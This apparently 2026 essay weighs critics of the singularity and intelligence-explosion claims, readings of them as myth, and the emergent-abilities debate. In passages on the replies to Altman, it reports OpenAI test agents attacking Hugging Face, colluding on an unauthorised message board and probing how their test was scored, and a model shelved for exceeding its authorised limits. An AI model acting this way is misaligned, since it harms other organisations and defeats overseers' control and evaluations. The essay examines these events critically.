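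The last reason is that performance can grow much more slowly than computing power. Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, and found that exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear gains. Thorstad adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Anyone who thinks intelligence grows in proportion to hardware would have to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent, and explain what that means.

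In chess and Go, the gains look linear partly because of the scale. Both games use Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly in rating, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of about ten per decade. This weakens Thorstad's evidence but supports his demand for a definition, because "intelligence is growing exponentially" means little until someone has chosen a scale and justified it.

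Thorstad invited his opponents to supply a measure that does grow exponentially. METR published one in 2025, reporting that the time horizon of leading AI systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This only partly meets Thorstad's challenge. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and computing power also grew exponentially over those years, so the trend does not show that developers are getting more out of each unit of computing power. A steady doubling time also means that relative growth is constant rather than accelerating. Another forum commenter, RobertM, asked what evidence short of an actual explosion would convince Thorstad. One reasonable answer would be a doubling time that kept shrinking while spending on chips and staff grew no faster than before.

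### Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis with the example of Turing's part in creating the computer. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries. Sceptics can agree that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. Thorstad also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but designed no computers.

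Chalmers allowed for this by letting a narrower ability, such as programming, take the place of intelligence. Thorstad thinks the Turing example doesn't work for that version either, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything or that his lead over ordinary people was small. Researchers can measure what Chalmers had to guess by studying AI systems that do research work. Cunningham and colleagues made an early, rough estimate that puts the gains below the threshold for an explosion, which so far favours Thorstad's view.

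Bostrom's defence uses a formula in which the rate of improvement equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is quality-adjusted design effort, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If design effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom instead assumes that recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence. The rate of improvement is then proportional to intelligence squared, so the growth exponent is 2.

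Bostrom supports his assumption that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises with a supposed history in which systems doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Under his formula, that history would imply that recalcitrance fell in the way he assumes. But Thorstad answers that a doubling of transistors is not a doubling of intelligence, and that chip-makers kept Moore's law going only by putting vastly more research into it. If recalcitrance rose in proportion to intelligence instead, Bostrom's formula would give linear growth.

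Bostrom introduced the 18-month figure with the word "suppose", so his defenders can treat it as an illustration, but then it isn't evidence. Their better reply is that Thorstad's history is mostly about chips, while the estimates of r that Chan and colleagues rely on are about software.

Thorstad sorts Bostrom's other arguments into two groups. Three describe plausible improvements that would probably run out, namely speeding up a simulated brain, giving a system more to read (such as the Library of Congress), and running it on better hardware. Language models have since been trained on far more text than any person could read, and they have improved enormously, but none became superintelligent as a result. The other two arguments restate the hope for an intelligence explosion, saying that a single clever insight might be enough or that a system might become good enough at general reasoning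 to improve itself. In 2024 Thorstad could fairly say that Bostrom had offered no evidence for either. METR's November assessment of Anthropic now provides some evidence for the second, though METR did not show that the gains are large enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

### Whether intelligence is one thing

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, goes further than Thorstad and denies that "smarter than humans" means anything. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), published on his blog The Technium, he argued that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, so a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus cannot be ranked on a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it put thousands of acorns, which no person can do, but nobody thinks squirrels are smarter than people. Kelly calls superhuman AI a myth mainly because he finds that the evidence doesn't support its assumptions,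 and he concedes that he might be wrong.

Kelly's objection doesn't defeat Good's definition, which needs no single scale of intelligence. A machine that surpasses everybody at every intellectual activity is ahead of them however the activities are weighted. An explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense requires even less, since the system only has to be very good at AI research. The objection is stronger against statements such as "a thousand times more intelligent", and so against the singularity hypothesis as Thorstad formulates it.

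Some of Kelly's other claims have not held up. He argued that a mind built to do everything would be mediocre at most of it, because engineers always have to make trade-offs. In 2026 the same general models write code, draft contracts and explain diagnoses, and do each better than most people. He also found "zero evidence" that AI was improving exponentially on any measure, which was reasonable before METR published its time horizons. His criticism of "thinkism", the belief that thought alone can solve problems, has held up better. Even the cleverest biologists who study ageing have to wait for cells to age. But AI researchers can run many of their experiments on computers, so they are usually limited by computing power.

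*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes a case against measuring intelligence on a single scale. If AI has an unfamiliar mixture of abilities, a high score on an IQ test does not show that it is good at other things, nor does a silly mistake show that it is unintelligent overall.

François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, made a related argument in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky quoted and answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the passages Yudkowsky quotes, Chollet holds that intelligence can't be separated from a body, an upbringing and a culture. He says that a clever child raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape", and that people with very high IQs do not take over the world. He also argues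 that civilisation builds better AI, and that no single brain, human or artificial, can do so alone. Finally, he argues that self-improving loops are common in robotics, investment and science, and that bottlenecks limit them to linear or S-curve progress.

Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson dismissed this on his blog as trivial and of no use for understanding AI. Yudkowsky used a coin to explain why. Someone who assumes every sequence of tosses is equally likely will still expect 50–50 after a thousand heads in a row, whereas someone who learns the coin's bias from past tosses does far better when there is a bias and only slightly worse when the coin is fair. The real world is full of patterns, so some methods are much more general than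 others.

Yudkowsky also argued that people are too alike for their differences to show the limits of intelligence. The failure of even the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets doesn't show that no human can. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go in three days, without studying human games, and surpassed what players had learned over centuries. This refutes the general rule that no single system can outdo what a civilisation has built up. It is weaker evidence about science, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, while a scientist may wait years to learn whether an idea was any good. Yudkowsky accepted that recent scientific progress had been roughly linear but blamed human bureaucracy, without offering evidence. As an example of a loop, he pointed to the world economy, which has long grown exponentially. That contradicts Chollet's claim that such loops can't produce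 exponential growth, though Thorstad would add that exponential growth isn't acceleration.

### The record up to 2025

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued from history rather than from the nature of intelligence. He counted "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good's paper. The count is correct, but most of those years were no test of Good's prediction, because nobody had built the machine it depends on.

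El Louadi's two pieces of statistical evidence are weaker than they look. The first is a smooth curve of AI progress with no sign of AI speeding up its own development, but he calculated it from the growth of computing power and an assumed law linking that power to performance, so it would have been smooth whatever was happening inside the companies. The second is that annual gains on a test called MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains had to shrink as models approached that limit.

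He dated the paper 30 November 2025. His observation that no explosion had happened is still correct, but the acceleration that METR later found at Anthropic had already begun by that date.

### The replies to Altman and Musk

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, of the University of Sydney, answered Altman within a week. In *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), they describe the singularity as machines exceeding human intelligence and repeatedly improving themselves, and say current systems do neither. They base their argument on three premises about how language models work.

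The first is that a model can't learn while it runs. Its internal settings, or weights, are fixed before anyone uses it, so the model that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July was unchanged afterwards. This is still true of the leading commercial models, but it doesn't rule out recursive self-improvement, because Good's machine designs its successors and need not alter itself. Riemer and Peter accept that models already generate training data and write code for improving AI systems, but they stress that people start and direct this work. Their claim that making a model smarter takes new "human-curated data" is too strong, as AlphaGo Zero showed.

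They also argue that AI systems have no goals of their own, only those people give them. An intelligence explosion doesn't require AI to have its own goals, since a company can give its systems the goal of building better AI. Riemer and Peter wrote that the models in the Hugging Face break-in were simply trying to solve the test OpenAI had set. METR's investigation in August partly supports them, because it found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. It also found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Nobody had told the agents to cooperate, even though their original goal came from people.

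Their last premise is Kelly's claim that machines and people can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, so it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that current systems have not exceeded human intelligence, because judging machines to be behind requires comparing the two.

Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, did more than complain that nobody had defined the word. He supplied five meanings himself and argued that the present fits none of them:

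- **Abundance.** AI has not brought the age of plenty that Musk promises.
- **Loss of control.** People can still switch the machines off.
- **Merger.** Human beings have not merged with AI through brain implants, as Kurzweil expects.
- **Unpredictability.** The future has not become impossible to foresee.
- **Good's machine.** No system surpasses people at everything.

The claim about control is the most doubtful of the five. Marcus points out that a person at OpenAI launched the test behind the Hugging Face attack, and that the company's ordinary safeguards would have prevented the attack. But people can switch off a machine only once they know what it is doing. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

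To assess the claim in Good's sense, Marcus used ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and counted no more than two that AI could do. One task was to convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Marcus made the count before Alpöge and Claude produced their Lean proof, so it may already be out of date, but it would have to be much higher to support Altman.

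Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, defines the singularity as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them, and says we are in its early stages. His example is a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem in the theory of quantum computing, which an AI system found within three days. The Riemann proof would fit too. Researchers could turn this definition into a measurement by tracking how long specialists take to understand each new result. They would first have to decide who counts as "people", because for centuries no individual has been able to follow all of science.

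### Undefined, unsupported and refuted

These critics reach three different verdicts, though they often sound as if they agree. Evidence can't count for or against an undefined claim until someone defines it. A defined but unsupported claim may be true, but its defenders have to find evidence for it. Defenders of a refuted claim have to change it or give it up. The same sentence can't be both undefined and refuted, and Marcus avoids this contradiction by calling Altman's statement undefined and then rejecting five definitions of it.

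Emergence claims mostly raise a different problem, about what the sudden appearance of an ability shows. Thorstad accepts that abilities can appear abruptly and calls this "a genuine empirical phenomenon", but he sees no argument from this to superintelligence. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell want evidence about what has changed inside a model before they call an ability emergent.

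| Verdict | Claim | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined | "We are in the singularity" (Altman, Musk) | Marcus |
| Undefined | A machine is "a thousand times more intelligent" than a person | Kelly, in The Technium |
| Defined but unsupported | General intelligence will grow hyperbolically until machines far exceed people | Thorstad |
| Defined but unsupported | More intelligent machines will always be proportionately better designers (Chalmers) | Thorstad |
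| Defined but unsupported | An intelligence explosion will follow from Good's machine | El Louadi |
| Refuted | Hardware doubled under roughly constant research effort (Bostrom's supposition) | Thorstad |
| Refuted | Good's machine already exists | Marcus |

Some of the sceptics' claims also belong in the table. Chollet claims in his title that an intelligence explosion is impossible, which is a defined claim, but his arguments don't support it. Kelly's claim that no measure of AI performance grows exponentially was defensible in 2017, but METR's time horizons have since refuted it.

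## The case that the claims work as myth

Kelly used "myth" for a belief that lacks evidence. Historians of religion and media scholars usually mean it in Malinowski and Midgley's sense, which leaves open whether the story is true. They ask why people believe in a coming singularity, who gains from the belief and what believers build because of it. But some write as if their answers ruled out an intelligence explosion.

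### Religious form

Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, makes the fullest comparison with religion. Early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt alienated from the world, longed for a heavenly replacement, and expected to live there in purified bodies. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) found the same elements in popular books on robots and AI, especially those by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

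Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, worked through the parallels in detail. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's books, the body takes the place of sin because people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. Moravec thought the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" was the worst part of a person's death. Evolution takes the place of God's plan. Both writers say it now works through technology and will soon produce machines far more intelligent than people. They predict that people will then copy their minds into machines ("uploading"), live for ever as software and, with enough computing power, simulate the dead accurately enough to bring them back. In the end, they predict, the whole universe will become a thinking computer.

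In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) also point out a similar order of events. In the Book of Revelation, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God replaces the old world with a new one. Moravec and Kurzweil likewise expect technology to create a paradise on Earth before machines replace biological life.

The historian David Noble traced the connection much further back in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He argued that some medieval Christians came to see the practical arts as a way to recover the perfection that Adam had lost, and that this hope passed down to the builders of nuclear weapons, spacecraft and AI. Those who expected to be saved were an elect, first monks and later scientists and engineers, almost all of them men. Noble claims that the modern hope descends from the medieval one as well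 as resembling it. This makes his case stronger than a list of parallels but also harder to establish, because Christianity influenced nearly everyone who built anything in medieval and early modern Europe, including many people whose aims were purely practical.

Geraci's most interesting evidence is a contrast with Japan. In Shinto, the sacred can be present in trees, rocks and things people make. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought flowers. Masahiro Mori, a roboticist, wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. Geraci concludes that people with different religious backgrounds tell different stories about machines, which researchers can check. His examples are mostly anecdotes, though, and one survey is evidence against his conclusion. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers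 when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave an even chance of this happening within about 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave an even chance within 74 years. The researchers weren't asked about immortality, so Geraci may still be right about uploading. But the expectation of superhuman machines doesn't look like a product of Christian culture alone.

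The comparison also fits some claims better than others. It fits Moravec's and Kurzweil's closely. Good's 1965 paper opens with the statement that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which sounds like prophecy, but none of the five steps in his argument relies on that statement. An intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it doesn't require anyone to have a new body. Kurzweil's description of his work as a "spiritual quest" is not evidence about the returns to research effort.

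In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, focuses on billionaires rather than authors. According to *The Singularity Cult* (Horgan, 2025), he treats superintelligence, immortality and the settlement of space as parts of one programme and asks what its wealthy backers want. In a talk about the book, he showed a clip of Altman saying that climate change will not be particularly hard to deal with once there is a really powerful superintelligence. Anyone who believes that has a reason to delay cutting emissions, so the belief can do harm even if superintelligence never arrives. According to a Lawfare account of the book, Becker also thinks people would do better to accept physical limits. That is a claim about physics and economics, and he needs evidence for it that does not depend on what Altman wants.

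John Horgan, a science journalist, debated Kurzweil at a "Singularity Summit" in 2008 and treated the singularity as a joke. He still thinks the idea is as far-fetched as ever, but he now finds it frightening because some of the richest and most politically connected people in the world have taken it up.

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, reduces stories about the end of the world to six steps and finds all six in current talk about AI. Thelot infers from this similarity that the warnings are less important for policy and more interesting as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties". Applying the same six steps to a warning that turned out to be correct would help test that inference.

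| Step | AI, as Thelot describes it | The ozone layer |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | Human bodies and minds are flawed | Spray cans and refrigerators release chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) into the air |
| Prophecy | AI will free people from their bodies | In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warn that CFCs destroy ozone |
| Tribulation | People lose their jobs and society is in upheaval | Skin cancer and crop damage increase |
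| Existential risk | A superintelligence without human values could destroy humanity | Severe ozone loss would threaten much of life on land |
| Intervention | A few researchers make AI safe | Governments agree in 1987 to phase out CFCs |
| Utopia | Abundance, and life as digital minds | The ozone layer recovers |

The last row is a poor match, since a repaired ozone layer is not a utopia, but the rest match well enough. One of Thelot's own examples of the middle steps is an asteroid that scientists divert at the last second, and astronomers do watch for asteroids. In February 2025 they briefly gave one, 2024 YR4, about a 3 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. More observations brought the figure close to zero within days. If correct and false warnings both go through these steps, the steps can't help anyone tell them apart.

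Thelot's better argument, made in passing, is that Wikipedia lists more than 200 dates on which somebody expected the world to end. Geraci similarly remarks in *Engineering Prophecies* that prophetic books have a poor record of predicting apocalypses. A long run of failures is a good reason to start out sceptical. But it is weaker evidence than it seems against predictions of extinction, because nobody would survive to record a correct one. The argument also groups dates that people worked out from scripture with forecasts based on measurements, and there is no reason to expect both kinds to fail equally often.

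### Myth as a tool

Other scholars focus on what people use the story for rather than where it came from. *The Digital Sublime* (2004), by the sociologist Vincent Mosco, examines the claims of early internet enthusiasts that cyberspace would end history, geography and politics. People had made similar promises about the telegraph, electricity and radio. Mosco agreed with the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre that the useful question about a myth is whether it is living or dead. He also argued that a technology influences society most after the wonder has worn off and people take it for granted.

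People have told such stories about AI from the start. Natale and Ballatore (2020), in *Imagining the thinking machine*, studied the field's first two decades, from the 1950s to the early 1970s. They found that enthusiasts used ideas from other fields to describe what the machines did, and assumed that the machines' shortcomings would soon disappear. Talk of emergent abilities makes that assumption much easier to maintain. If abilities can appear without warning in larger models, a defender can respond to any failure by telling critics to wait for the next model. The reply is sometimes right, and language models have got past many failures that critics thought permanent. But unless the defender says how much larger the next model has to be, no result could show that the reply is wrong.

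*Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) offers the analysis that bears most directly on emergence. It begins with the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that modern people had stopped believing in mysterious forces because they assumed that they could, in principle, master everything by calculation. Deep learning, the technique behind current AI, consists entirely of calculation, yet Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who wrote a standard AI textbook, said it was "still a kind of magic", and Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, called it alchemy. Campolo and Crawford use "enchanted determinism" for talk that presents AI as both beyond explanation and highly accurate. People who accept both ideas stop asking who is responsible. If nobody understands the system, its makers can say they couldn't have known about a harm. If it is more accurate than people, there seems to be little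 reason to argue with its results.

Campolo and Crawford's first case is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A reporter for *Wired* called one of its moves beautiful and said no human would have made it. They answer that the program was only doing mathematical optimisation on a scale beyond any person. They wrongly say it analysed every possible move, which no computer could do in Go. The surprise was also partly measured, since DeepMind's researchers said the program had calculated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000.

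The other case is more serious. In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that a program could tell from photographs on a dating site whether a person was gay. It was right 81 per cent of the time for men and 71 per cent for women. Human judges were right 61 and 54 per cent of the time. All the faces were white. Wang and Kosinski couldn't say which features the program relied on, and suggested that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can interpret. Campolo and Crawford object that the accuracy figures had taken the place of an explanation. A government that punishes homosexuality could use such a program without having to show that it worked or explain why.

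They did not discuss emergent abilities, which Wei, Tay and colleagues defined two years later, but their analysis also applies to that idea. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes what a new model can do as "discovered, not designed". That is a fair description of how developers learn what a model can do. A company could also use the phrase as an excuse, by selling an ability while it works and calling it unforeseeable when it causes harm.

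Unpredictability can equally be a reason to hold a company more responsible. A drug company that can't foresee side effects has to run trials before it sells the drug. Emergence works as an excuse only if people assume that a company can't test for what it can't predict. Thomasen and Kellen (2025), in *Smoke & Mirrors*, describe appeals to magic as a strategy for avoiding legal and moral responsibility. Campolo and Crawford are more careful, because they find the same language among engineers, critics and the public, and don't think marketing explains it all. A critic would need something like a company's internal correspondence to show that it chose its words to escape blame. Even a company that uses emergence as an excuse might be telling the truth about what it could foresee.

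Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked at how similar stories reach governments. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the idea that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity, and found many bold claims with little support. Politicians had acted on the idea anyway. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction to the European Parliament in 2023, and in 2024 California's legislature passed a safety bill that the governor vetoed. Bareis and colleagues conclude that such futures can be neither proved nor disproved and that people can only judge how plausible they are. This may be right about a whole scenario that ends in disaster, but it is too strong for the steps along the way, since researchers can measure whether AI speeds up AI research. Bareis and colleagues also searched only two databases of peer-reviewed work, so they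 missed most of the technical literature, which researchers publish as preprints and company reports.

### Belief in general intelligence as a conspiracy theory

The journalist Will Douglas Heaven compares belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a conspiracy theory in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an October 2025 essay for MIT Technology Review. AGI means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. Heaven (2025) says a conspiracy theory needs a scheme flexible enough to survive disappointment, a better future for those who uncover a hidden truth, and hope of salvation, and he finds all three in talk about AGI. He also says that the analogy is imperfect and that he doesn't mean to dismiss what AI researchers have achieved.

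The term has been flexible from the start. Around 2007, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" to the researcher Ben Goertzel as a book title. Legg told Heaven that he had no especially clear definition and did not feel he needed one. Definitions have multiplied since. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* reports that a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI used a system's ability to generate $100 billion in profit as the test. So people in the industry can define the term precisely when a contract depends on it, though this definition measures profit.

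Heaven's main example of faith surviving disappointment is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Many enthusiasts had expected more from it and moved their predictions back. Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking at McMaster University, told Heaven about a group in Arizona whose members believed they were immortal. When one died, the others decided that the person must have done something wrong. The comparison is unfair to the people who revised their forecasts. The Arizona group could explain away any death, whereas someone who expected AGI in 2027 and now expects it in 2030 has responded to evidence. The people who said that progress would resume also had a point, since the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic began in the month the essay came out.

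David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Heaven that he had things "completely backwards", and that the real article of faith is the belief that AGI won't happen. Each may be right about some people. An unnamed executive at an AI company told the magazine that the predicted date for AGI always has to be six months to a year away, because the company can't recruit people from the trading firm Jane Street if it is any further off.

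### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The executive's remark is an example of something sociologists have studied for decades. In "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy" (1948), Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is about to fail and hurry to withdraw their money. Since the 1990s Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of technology, and others have applied the idea to research. Van Lente described how a promise can turn into a requirement. Somebody says that a technology could reach a certain level. Engineers and managers start to treat that level as a goal, and sponsors give them money and time to work on it. Once competitors do the same, a company needs to reach the goal to survive. In a 2006 review, Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente described how expectations attract investment, make new work respectable and coordinate people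 who have never met.

The best-known case is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the period to two years. To make a more advanced chip, a manufacturer needs new optical equipment, chemicals and design software from different companies, each of which has to start work years ahead. A supplier loses sales if it is ready too early or too late. A forecast that everyone believes solves this problem by giving them all the same date. From 1992 the American industry set out the dates in a formal roadmap, which later became international and listed the technical problems that companies had to solve by each year. Moore came to call his law a self-fulfilling prophecy.

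Belief alone was not enough to make a forecast come true. Around 2000, Intel expected its processors to reach about 10 gigahertz within roughly a decade. Intel and its competitors had every reason to try, but the chips became too hot and speeds levelled off at around 4 gigahertz. The doubling of components continued because physics still allowed it and because companies spent far more on research, as Thorstad stresses. The forecast of doubling influenced the timing and the spending, but it could do so only where there was still room to improve.

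A forecast can draw in money and talent even when the forecaster means it as a reason to stop. Heaven recounts that Yudkowsky, who expects AGI to kill everybody, is credited with introducing Peter Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, and that Thiel then became one of its first big investors. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Yudkowsky plainly did not intend this. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes a similar accusation against the people most vocal about existential risk.

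Forecasts about AI are harder to use as tests when the forecasters can help make them come true. If Altman predicts that AI systems will produce novel insights in a given year, and thousands of people at his company spend that year trying to make it happen, success is mainly evidence that they carried out a plan. It is much weaker evidence that he was right about why AI progresses. A failed forecast is more informative because it failed despite their efforts.

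The returns to research effort, r, are less exposed to this problem than the speed of progress is. Enthusiasm mostly affects what goes into research. A company that believes an explosion is coming hires more people and buys more chips, which speeds up progress whether or not the belief is correct. Because r compares what comes out of research with what goes in, extra money can speed up progress without raising r. Researchers testing the idea of an intelligence explosion should therefore rely more on r than on the speed of progress, provided that they count all the money, staff and chips. However, if companies train their models for the tasks that researchers use to measure progress, scores will rise faster than general ability, and estimates of r that rely on those scores will be too high.

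A prediction can also prevent what it predicts, which Merton called a suicidal prophecy. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in "We Must Pace the Frontier" that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" and called on companies to coordinate their pace. Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. If companies slowed down enough, an intelligence explosion might fail to happen because people had predicted it.

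Events influenced most of these decisions more than prophecy did. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, warned of losing control of civilisation and asked for a six-month pause, but no leading company announced that it was stopping. OpenAI stopped after its own agents had attacked another company. Amodei's essay is a clearer case of prophecy having an influence, since he gives the approach of self-improving AI as a reason to go slower. The pauses so far have been partial, and too short to explain why the yearly figures show no explosion.

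After a longer slowdown, believers could say that the explosion would have come if people had not prevented it, an excuse that would be hard to check. The ozone layer shows how a warning can remain testable after people have acted on it. Molina and Rowland named a chemical process, other scientists then measured the chlorine compounds and the falling ozone, and in 1985 a team reported the hole over Antarctica. These measurements confirmed the theory before the ozone disappeared. Anyone predicting an intelligence explosion could do the same by saying what r, or the number Burtsev calls the recursive reproduction number, should be before any slowdown begins.

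### Where a belief comes from

Philosophers call rejecting a claim because of its origin the genetic fallacy. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest and physicist, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it sounded to him like Genesis. Hoyle had a fair point about the resemblance, but physical evidence settled the matter. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson detected faint radiation coming from every part of the sky, which Hoyle's own theory could not easily explain.

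Campolo and Crawford give another example. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI with alchemy to embarrass AI's supporters. But Robert Boyle and Isaac Newton both practised alchemy, and historians of science have since found more continuity between alchemy and chemistry than Dreyfus assumed, so a field with roots in magic can still become a science.

Religious groups can make testable claims too. The Panacea Society, which began in Bedford in 1919, believed that a sealed box left by the prophetess Joanna Southcott held the secret of eternal peace, and that the bishops of England had to gather to open it. The bishops ignored the invitation, so nobody checked. But the society also gave away squares of linen on which its leader had breathed. Thousands of people put them in tap water, drank the water and wrote back to say how they felt. Any doctor could have compared their health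 with that of people who drank plain water. Geraci and Robinson tell the society's story because scholars met on its lawn in 2018 to discuss AI and the apocalypse.

Geraci avoids the fallacy. He writes that the promises of Moravec and Kurzweil matter because they shape public discussion, "whether or not they are plausible". Thelot commits it by arguing that the warnings should carry less weight in policy because they resemble older prophecies.

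The origin of a belief does affect the value of testimony as evidence. If people would expect a singularity whatever the facts were, because the story comforts or flatters them, then the number of people who expect it is weak evidence that it will happen. A reader who accepts Geraci's account should therefore give less weight to the worry about automated AI research that most of Field and colleagues' participants shared. This weakens one reason to believe in the risk, but it isn't evidence against the risk and doesn't change any measurements.

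The same applies to financial interest. Heaven writes that the myth of AGI serves the leaders of Silicon Valley more than anybody else, and companies that sell AI certainly gain when investors expect extraordinary results. Drug companies have a similar interest in their drugs. Regulators respond by requiring trials, and they would be wrong to conclude that no drug works. It makes sense to ask AI companies for their data and have outsiders check it, as Chan and colleagues also ask.

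### What would count against the myth reading

Some of the claims made by people who call the singularity a myth are themselves hard to refute. Ballatore and Natale (2023), in *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI*, argue that the long debate about whether machines can think has helped sustain the myth of the thinking machine. On this view, critics sustain the myth by attacking it, and failures only lead to another revival. If successes strengthen the myth as well, then no laboratory result could count against Ballatore and Natale's theory, and it would be as untestable as they consider the believers' claims to be.

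The claim that AI predictions work as myth can be tested if it is about behaviour. A myth strengthened by failure should keep its supporters after a failure, and the history of AI funding suggests that this is only partly true. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not delivered what its researchers had promised, and British support for the field shrank. American funding fell sharply in the same decade, and again in the late 1980s. Sponsors noticed the failures and acted on them, as they would with any disappointing research programme. The public went on reading about thinking machines, and researchers returned to the idea when they had new methods. So the story survived, but for years at a time it lost much of the fundraising power that worries scholars.

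The myth reading would also be weaker if believers shortened their forecasts after good results and lengthened them by similar amounts after bad ones, as ordinary forecasters do. It would be weaker still if they could say beforehand what would make them give up, which few of Field and colleagues' participants could do. If Mosco is right that wonder wears off, talk of the singularity should fade as AI becomes an everyday tool. Yet in 2026 more people than ever were using AI at work, and the heads of the largest companies were talking about the singularity more than before. Perhaps the wonder needs longer to wear off, as Mosco set no date.

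The claim that the talk is all marketing is the easiest to test, because marketing should not cost more than it brings in. OpenAI gave up a planned product when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it would have had little reason to do if it were only pretending to worry about its models. Fear of lawsuits or regulators could also explain the decision. Under either explanation, people at OpenAI must have thought the model could do real damage, though they need not have believed in a singularity.

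## Whether abilities appear suddenly or only seem to

When a company calls an AI ability unforeseeable and a critic calls that an excuse, they disagree about something researchers can check. If abilities appear suddenly, measurements of smaller models should give no sign of them. From 2022 to 2025, researchers debated this by testing language models of different sizes and changing how they scored the answers.

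### The plots of 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) began the dispute with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which collected published test results for several families of language models, each built by one company to much the same design at different sizes. They plotted each model's score against the amount of computation used to train it. In most of the tests, the model saw a few solved examples before answering a new question. On the plots they singled out, the smaller models did no better than chance, and scores rose steeply above a certain size. McKenzie notes that other researchers cited the paper more than 5,500 times in four years.

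One plot shows how well models add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. The smaller versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, got almost nothing right. Scores first rose sharply with the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which took about 2 × 10²² calculations to train. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as many calculations to show the same rise.

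Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, is a more striking case. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance after seeing one solved example. Its developers saw that scores had stayed flat as the models grew, and thought the design or training method might be to blame. They suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, which has the same basic design as GPT-3 but 540 billion parameters, and it did clearly better than chance, so their explanation was wrong.

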